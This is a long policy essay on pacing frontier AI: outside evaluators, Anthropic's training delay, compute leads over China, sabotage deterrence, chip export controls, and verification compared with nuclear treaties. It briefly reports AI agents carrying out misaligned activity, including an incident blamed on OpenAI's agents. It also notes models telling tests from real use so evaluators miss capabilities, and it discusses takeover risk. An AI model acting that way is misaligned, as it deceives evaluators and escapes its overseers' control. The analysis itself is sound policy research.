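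Developers have made more progress on outside evaluation than on any agreement about speed. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

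METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In its first results, it estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, a share that rivals could not have learned from public benchmarks.

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies' arrangements fall short of full employee-like access, partly because companies have intellectual property to protect. This need for protection results from competition, since the details that would best reassure a rival may also help it catch up.

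The evaluators' independence is also disputed. The American Conservative points out that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Findings would be easier to trust if they came from several evaluators with different funders.

### Anthropic slows down first

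On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would slow down without waiting for its rivals. It had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if this work was unfinished in January.

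Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of about 60 to 90 days, risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that provides the power to block models whose safeguards do not match their capabilities.

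Anthropic's six-week training delay would use up a substantial share of a small lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up about half of that lead. It would use up 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese rival.

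The delay probably set Anthropic back less than its length suggests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time. Better security also protects Anthropic's lead from theft, so a company concerned only with winning might have accepted part of the delay.

Outsiders can't confirm the delay either, because they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month when it published its share prospectus in October, and had warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. But Anthropic kept selling new products, releasing Opus 5.5 ten days after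 the first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors weren't very worried about the delay, but it doesn't show that they welcomed it, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a better argument. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company promoted in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Amodei's November proposals were stricter and left states free to go further, so it matters which version Anthropic supports when Congress writes a law.

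OpenAI responded within hours but did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's six weeks. Echoing Anthropic's language, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and asked every frontier company to promise never to build superintelligence at the cost of losing control. Their statement contained no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement.

### How much developers spend on safety

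No published series compares how much compute, staff or money developers put into safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but gives no number. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic around the end of August, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", but without figures nobody can check his statement or Amodei's.

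OpenAI made the best-known commitment in July 2023, when it promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, on research into controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised compute. The percentage was also misleading because it applied to a fixed stock, so the pledge would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's growing compute even if the company had kept it. Measured by data-centre power capacity, 20% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023 would have been about 2% of what it had at the end of 2025.

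Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. These figures measure a shift from capability to safety, but not the share of staff now working on safety, and the new jobs include security and compliance as well as alignment research.

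Few figures for safety spending are in dollars, but The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about what Anthropic pays SpaceX every five days to rent data centres. This is only one contract, so it can't be used to estimate Anthropic's total safety spending.

Even complete accounts would leave room for disagreement about what counts as safety spending. Securing model weights protects the public from misuse of stolen models and also protects the company's most valuable property. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. Delaying a training run may cost more than any item in the safety budget but would not appear there. Useful figures would need common definitions and separate totals for compute, staff and time.

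### Competing to be safer

Amodei's "race to the top" is supposed to work partly through recruitment. He describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says he has seen customers and the press have a similar effect.

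The spread of embedded evaluators is the best example from 2026. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, Altman promised within days to follow, and 17 days after the essay six companies signed an accord that included outside evaluation. Anthropic's commitment probably helped, but the Hugging Face incident had put every company under pressure at the same time. OpenAI's agents had caused the incident, so OpenAI had reason to accept evaluators regardless of what Anthropic did.

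Amodei says a leader has the most influence over its rivals' practices, but its progress also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, because rivals then copy its speed as well as its standards. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards while in second place.

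Competition of this kind works best for precautions that recruits and customers can see. Recruits and customers can tell whether a company gave outside evaluators access, but not whether it spent enough time testing a model it has not made public. The practice that spread fastest among the companies in 2026 was one they could see, and it did not require any company to train more slowly.

### What close rivalry can and cannot show

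OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic postponed a training run when neither had a clear lead, so close competition does not force companies to abandon every precaution.

Whether developers would have been more careful with a larger lead is much harder to judge, because there are few cases to compare. Testers had six months with GPT-4 when OpenAI had no close rival, and Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months when, by its own account, it was several months ahead. In the second half of 2026, the pauses and delays among developers that were nearly level lasted from two weeks to about six. This is what we would expect if companies use part of any lead they have to be more careful.

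But the cases differ in other ways. The models posed different dangers, testing methods improved, and delaying a public release sets a developer back less than delaying training. The companies also chose which delays to announce. After July 2026, the Hugging Face incident affected all of them, so their behaviour may reflect shared alarm more than the gaps between them.

A better test would compare how long companies spend on safety before and after the gap between them changes, with no major accident in between. Embedded evaluators could record when each model finishes training, when testing ends and when the company begins to use it. If one company pulled well ahead, those records would show whether it spent the extra months on safety or used them to extend its lead.

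## What a lead can buy and what a follower can threaten

A leader can use part of its lead to work on safety, or share some of what it knows in exchange for a follower's restraint. A follower can threaten to disable the leader's data centres. Cloud companies and governments also have leverage because they control the chips that developers need. Most of these arguments concern the race between the United States and China, but cloud companies matter mainly in the race between companies.

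### Spending a compute lead on safety

When Amodei called for pacing, he accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down more than that. With a lead of a few months, these companies have little room to slow down.

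Parrack argues that the lasting American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not the lead of a few months in research. A country that slows its research still has its chips. Parrack's version of pacing would slow research, for example by capping the compute used for it, but would not slow the deployment of AI.

Suppose an American laboratory has 3.5 times the research compute of its Chinese rival. It can match the rival with 29% (1 / 3.5) of its compute, which leaves 71% for safety, security and customers. If it uses 57% for research, it has twice the rival's research compute and, with a research elasticity of 0.5, works about 1.4 times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other compute gaps.

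| Compute advantage | Share that matches the rival | Share that gives twice the rival's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3.5 to 1 | 29% | 57% |
| 16 to 1 | 6% | 13% |

The last row is there because estimates differ widely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an IFP estimate that top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.

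Compute that a country doesn't use for research can run AI in its economy and armed forces. If the United States has nine times China's compute and China uses half of its own for research, the United States could match that research and have 17 times as much compute left over as China. If it has five times China's compute, the low end of the estimates, it would have nine times as much left over.

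Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow developers down at all, because haste causes setbacks. Forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. But OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within weeks of losing the lead in November, so avoiding such setbacks would probably offset only a short slowdown.

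*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a more detailed plan. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and capability research would be limited to a fixed share. In one illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other non-capability research rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute would therefore earn money, which makes the plan easier for companies to accept but limits how much it adds to safety research.

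Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a laboratory's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. An American laboratory under this cap with 3.5 times the total compute of a Chinese rival would have about as much compute for capability research as the rival would if it spent half of its own that way.

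Ordinary safety rules cost far less than this. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander puts the annual budgets of the evaluators METR and Apollo Research at $5 million and $15 million. From these, he assumes a large developer would pay $25 million for similar tests, or about a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1%. He adds another 1% for likely later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

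A 2% cost would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. Even if every American developer had to spend an extra 20% on monitoring, as OpenAI did for some of its work, the advantage would still be about 8.3 times. But Alexander was estimating the cost of the laws under discussion in 2025, not the cost of deliberate delays like Anthropic's.

### Would China overtake a slower America?

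A leader that matches its rival's research compute can still lose its lead, because the follower also learns from the leader. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. Chinese developers can distill models, copy methods, and buy training data for less once it is a few months old. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

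If American research slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects limits on American research compute to use up much of the lead, but probably not all of it. Releasing finished models later might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese developers would also get access to each model later. But a delayed release would do less for safety, because American companies' internal models would keep improving just as fast.

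This reply is weaker if American companies are already stopping the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on the pace of American research.

China could also pool its compute in one national project. In the scenario behind AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an earlier forecast, China pools two-thirds of its compute. If China has 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, the project would have 1.7 to 1.9 million, about as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The leading American laboratory would then have far less than a 3.5-to-1 advantage.

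The United States could match a project of that size with 7% to 13% of its own compute. But that compute belongs to competing companies, and the government would have to help or force them to combine it. Pooling would also be difficult for China, whose companies would lose chips they need for their customers and have to make different kinds of chips at scattered sites work together.

A failure of export controls would weaken Parrack's argument more. Alexander cites an IFP projection that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with it. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips, the advantage could fall to about 2 to 1. If the national ratio fell from 9 to 2 and each laboratory kept the same share of its country's compute, the American laboratory would go from having 3.5 times as much compute as the Chinese one to having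 0.8 times as much. It could then no longer slow down without falling behind. The United States could stop pacing if it saw this happening, but smuggled chips are hard to count.

The lead could also disappear by accident, since nobody knows exactly how large it is. If China got three months ahead while America was pacing, an American laboratory that returned to full speed and worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would catch up in about three and a half months. China would also have less to copy once it was in front, and in Gan's model the flow of knowledge from the former leader stops altogether. But a better AI model would speed up China's own research, and if the first country to reach a certain capability wins for good, America could lose in the few months it needs to catch up.

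Policymakers may never consider a lead large enough to let them slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Officials who want a larger lead so that they can develop AI at a safer pace also tend to treat China's talent, electricity or factories as signs that the lead is about to vanish. Without an agreed number, they can argue for extending any lead before slowing down.

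### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader may also use its lead to bargain. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead partly to gain leverage in international negotiations. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China is more likely to cooperate if America is comfortably ahead. But a leader that is far ahead has less reason to offer anything in return.

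In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from July 2022, Stafford and Trager model a race between two countries developing AI. The leader is some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, a country can pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both countries. Each discovery is immediately useful, and more so to a country that has it alone. Any discovery may also turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner and harms the loser.

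Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first and keeps that discovery to itself. The follower receives tested technology without paying for research, and accidents are rarer because only one country is experimenting. If either country breaks the deal, both race from then on.

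In one example, research produces a discovery in 40% of periods, and 10% of discoveries are transformative. Winning has a payoff of 1 per period, and losing has a payoff of −4.

| Leader's gap | Follower's preference | Leader's preference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Accept the deal | Share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Accept the deal | Keep its discoveries | Race |

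A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader three discoveries ahead is so likely to win that it would rather risk a race than share. A gap of two discoveries equals about five periods of research, and the race would last 25 periods on average if only the leader did research.

The deal depends on the leader being afraid to lose. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. When ordinary discoveries have low value, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. When their value is very high, there is no gap at which both sides are willing to make one.

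Paying the follower to stop would be simpler, but the payments might not last. Without shared technology, the gap grows until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A follower that expects this will resume research before it falls too far behind, so the leader has little reason to start paying. Sharing discoveries keeps the follower close enough to punish a broken promise. In some cases, though, payments would work and sharing would not, particularly when discoveries are rare and the gap grows slowly.

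The deal doesn't require perfect monitoring. If the leader can't tell whether the follower is doing secret research, the deal can still hold when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful, because the follower gains little by cheating. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can instead share a discovery at fixed intervals. Stafford and Trager test these two problems separately, so they don't show that a deal would hold if neither country could monitor the other.

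Stafford and Trager compare the bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without the weapons objected, and some could have built a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

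It is unclear how much of this restraint the bargain explains. Some countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Several studies find that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

Chinese developers already obtain many American discoveries without a deal, so a promise to share them gives China less reason to accept an AI bargain. Washington would have to offer something China can't easily copy, such as safety methods that American companies keep private, or access to advanced chips. But access to chips would also narrow the compute gap, which could give China a better chance of winning and make it less willing to hold back. Renting chips to China would be safer for the United States than selling them, because the United States could end the rental if China broke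 the deal.

### Threatening to disable data centres

A follower with nothing to trade might still restrain the leader by threatening its data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that this threat already exists. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the AI Futures Project's plan for US-China cooperation also uses the threat of sabotage.

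The name recalls nuclear deterrence, in which a nuclear-armed state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but here the follower has to act before the leader finishes.

An invented example shows what the threat requires. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country. If the leader races ahead, it gets 4 and the follower gets 0, unless the follower successfully sabotages the leader's project, in which case each gets 2. If sabotage has a 60% chance of success, the leader expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.8, from racing ahead. It holds back because restraint is worth 3.

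The leader also has to believe the follower would carry out the threat. Sabotage is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, to the follower, which is better than 0. But suppose sabotage might also start a war that each country values at −10. The follower would then gain from sabotage only if the chance of war was below about 11%. If the leader thinks the chance is much higher, it may treat the threat as a bluff.

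The follower must also know when to act. Training a decisive model may look like training an ordinary one, so a country that waits for proof may act too late, and one that acts on suspicion may attack a harmless project. Supporters of deterrence can answer that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. A leader that doesn't know exactly what would provoke an attack may be more cautious, and the two governments could agree on warning signs and talk before either acts. This answer is more convincing if both governments stay calm than if each expects the other to win within weeks.

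Escalation is a more serious danger. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. If governments believe that the first country to build AGI can dominate all others, they have a reason to attack before a rival gets there, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use AGI that way. The same belief makes a threat of sabotage credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think that carefully designed deterrence might be a safer alternative to racing, alongside cooperation. They also doubt that winning would bring complete dominance, and governments that shared this doubt would have less reason to attack.

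A wide capability gap could weaken the follower's threat. Noahpinion argues that the country with the better AI might be able to hack its rival while using the same AI to defend itself. A follower that fell far behind might then be unable to disrupt a data centre covertly and have only physical attacks left, which are much more likely to start a war. If the follower saw this coming, a leader that extended its lead to feel more secure could give it a reason to strike early, while it could still do so covertly.

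If copies of the model and its methods survived, sabotage would also only delay a project. That delay might be useful because it would give the follower time to catch up or both sides time to negotiate. But this kind of deterrence targets one country's bid for dominance, and it does little to prevent an accident in a project that neither side considers threatening enough to stop.

### What cloud companies can withhold

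American companies that own data centres have leverage over the American developers that rent them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mostly on Amazon and Google. Some of Anthropic's suppliers, such as Google and SpaceX, are also its rivals.

A cloud company could raise its prices, refuse to renew a contract or reserve its newest chips for its own lab. If Anthropic had added only Colossus 1 to the compute it had at the end of 2025, losing that data centre would cut its compute by 19% and, assuming a research elasticity of 0.5, slow its research by about 10%. The immediate damage could be worse if the loss interrupted a large training run.

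But SpaceX would lose much of the rent that Anthropic pays it. Contracts and competition between cloud companies also limit what any one of them can demand. The rental agreements show that developers depend on these companies, but they don't show that any cloud company has used that dependence to change a developer's behaviour. A government could use this dependence more easily, for example by requiring cloud companies to rent large amounts of compute only to developers that meet safety standards.

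### What governments can withhold

A government that controls chip exports can restrict a whole country's developers. The United States requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world and bars exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. But a Chinese company could avoid these rules by renting the chips in another country. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

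A new American rule also covers rented compute. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

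The rule can also apply to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts providing this much compute to Chinese companies. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because the American government sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted to China.

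If China lost a quarter of its compute, an American advantage of 9 to 1 would become 12 to 1, provided the original ratio counted rented chips. The actual effect will depend on enforcement. Officials will decide on licences case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). That discretion gives Washington something to offer in negotiations, but it also gives chip companies a reason to lobby for exceptions.

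RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have substantially slowed China's progress by raising its costs, though they aren't an absolute barrier. It also notes that the controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough for one important model, but it will have fewer left for experiments and for serving customers.

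Withholding chips can also reduce a government's future leverage. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls pushed Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and write software for Chinese chips. Castro leads a research institute whose supporters include corporations, but Huawei's growth does suggest that controls encourage substitutes. Huawei's chips are still much less efficient than Nvidia's, however.

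The Trump administration has also tried to keep some leverage by allowing chip sales to China. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes an arrangement that allowed conditional exports to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. A government can threaten to stop future sales, but it can't take back chips already sold, which help China train better models in the meantime.

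Whether the United States should withhold chips from China or keep China dependent on them therefore depends on how soon the most dangerous capabilities will arrive. If they are two or three years away, China's shortage of chips now matters more than the chip industry it might build in ten years. Over a contest lasting decades, China could stop needing American chips, which would leave Washington with much less to threaten or offer.

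## What outsiders can see: compute and nuclear arsenals

Rival governments are unlikely to hold back unless each can check what the other is doing. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, spent five decades working on this problem for nuclear weapons. How much their experience would help an AI agreement between the United States and China depends on what outsiders can see of nuclear arsenals and of compute.

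### Missiles, bombers and deployed warheads

The first treaties on nuclear arsenals limited weapons that were too big to hide. Satellites can photograph missile silos, bombers on runways and submarines in port, and they were the only way the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check on each other under the SALT I agreements of 1972. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, attributes the lack of inspections to Soviet fears that inspectors would spy.

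Photographs can't show how many warheads a missile carries. The 1991 START treaty therefore assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, which gave an upper limit rather than a count. The later New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let inspectors check the actual number of warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

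The United States and Russia each updated their declared figures every six months and could inspect the other 18 times a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. On some visits, inspectors counted the warheads on a single missile. The host could cover the warheads but had to cover each one separately, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Inspectors could therefore count the warheads without seeing how they were designed. Because the host had already declared its figures, a single count that didn't match could expose a false declaration.

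The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011. They carried out 328 inspections in total, and by February 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

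Once inspections stopped, American intelligence could still rule out a large Russian violation of New START, but it could no longer rule out a small one. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes the American assessment for 2024, which expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

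New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Trump wants any new treaty to include China, which has refused. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought, according to Chinese and Russian accounts reported in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026). They also pledged talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026). They did not agree on a successor to New START, so for now each country has to rely on satellites and spies again.

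### Stored warheads and nuclear material

Even when fully in force, New START covered less than half of each arsenal. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives expert estimates of about 4,000 warheads for each country, of which about 1,700 are deployed. That is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry. The rest are in storage, and satellite images can't show whether a bunker is full or empty.

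The material for making warheads is also hard to count from a distance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. Its inspectors weigh containers, take samples, seal stores and install cameras. They aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the agency estimates one bomb requires. Critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much.

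These checks have worked well at declared sites. Baker finds no case of a country trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the agency's full inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspectors missed, and Iraq came close to making a bomb in the early 1990s. The agency has since gained the power to investigate suspicious sites in countries that accept stricter rules, but it still depends on intelligence agencies to tell it where to look.

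### Chips

AI chips are in one respect easier to monitor than uranium, because very few factories can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, so governments could record them as they leave its factories. Chips made for Huawei in China would need similar monitoring there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer can spread one training run across many sites.

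Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that inspectors can detect, but a chip in a crate looks like any other electronic part. Smugglers already move chips into China, and nobody has a complete list of where existing chips are.

Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites straight away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also describes live video tours, in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. Future chips could be located by how quickly they reply to messages from servers in known places. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But someone who extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake the reply from elsewhere, so this method needs chips that are more secure than today's.

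Some rules require a more accurate chip count than others. If inspectors missed 1% of China's chips, the uncounted chips would equal about 25,000 H100s, or roughly 2% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. That error would hardly matter for a limit on China's total compute. But at 40% of their top speed, the missing chips could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about two months, so the same error would make a ban on training runs of that size impossible to verify.

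### Data centres seen from above

Large data centres are the closest thing in AI to missile silos. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest go from empty land to operation in under two years, and much of the construction is visible from space. Anyone can buy satellite images, so outsiders can follow a build-up without a spy agency. SemiAnalysis, a research company, sells its own satellite-based estimates to businesses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

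Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and building permits, then looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power they can use:

chip and server power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

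Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site it estimates at 100 megawatts probably uses between 71 and 140. The cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two. Mistaking one type of cooling for another once produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size.

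Estimating compute from power adds another source of error, because a photograph of the roof doesn't show which chips are inside. If a Chinese site that seemed to contain Huawei chips actually contained smuggled chips from Nvidia's newest generation, it could have about 2.5 times as much compute as analysts thought.

Analysts also have to find the site first. Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies have to file permits. Smaller data centres can escape notice, and some of Amazon's hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. A government trying to hide a site could also withhold the permits and announcements that Epoch AI uses. American and Chinese intelligence agencies probably know more than Epoch AI, but they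 don't disclose how much more.

### What the chips are doing

Outsiders who know where the chips are still can't tell from this what a developer uses them for. Even the total each developer uses is uncertain, because developers rent from cloud companies under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI says its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic could change by 10–25% depending on whether they include chips that cloud companies use to sell these developers' models. None of these figures shows how a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research.

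*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a model for criminals takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one, and that at most the code and data differ. Uranium enrichment raises a similar problem, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can take a sample and measure how enriched the uranium is.

Training AI models and running them for customers often leave different patterns in electricity use and network traffic, which inspectors might learn to recognise. Researchers have only begun to test this against deliberate cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip during training, customer use and work unrelated to AI. In some of the recordings, the chip was secretly used for training when it was supposed to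 be running a model for customers.

But even a perfect test for training wouldn't show how much compute goes into capability research. When thousands of AI agents write code and design experiments for their own developer, the chips are running finished models, as they would for customers. And safety researchers often train models. To check a rule like Larsen and Dean's, which would limit capability research to a fixed share of compute, an inspector would have to know what the work was for, usually by seeing the code, the instructions to the agents or the research plans.

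These are also what developers most want to keep secret. New START's inspectors could count warheads without uncovering them because the treaty limited only their number. An inspector checking the purpose of an experiment needs to know much more. METR's staff saw some of this information at Anthropic, but only by invitation. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to give the other's inspectors that much access.

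### What the finished model can do

Outsiders can see a country's progress on nuclear weapons more easily than its progress on AI. A nuclear test shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles into the air. A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. There is no comparable signal when a developer finishes training a powerful AI model, and the developer can use the model internally for months without telling anyone.

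Outsiders who get access to a model have to test it, which is less reliable than weighing plutonium. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts model testing with nuclear inspections, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Researchers can't yet produce evidence from a model's inner workings that all experts would accept.

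Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the right model. A developer could show them a weaker one, or train the model further after the test. Secure hardware could confirm that the tested model is the one in use without revealing the model's parameters, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded government. Shavit notes that once a model exists, its owner can copy it without leaving a trace that outsiders could detect.

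Capability can also rise without new hardware. Mertens and colleagues found that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given test score. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of progress comes from refining models after their initial training and letting them use more compute when answering. A limit on the size of the initial training run would not cover either.

### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

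Most proposals begin with declarations, as the nuclear treaties did. Each country would say which chips it has and what it is using them for, and inspectors would look for false or missing entries.

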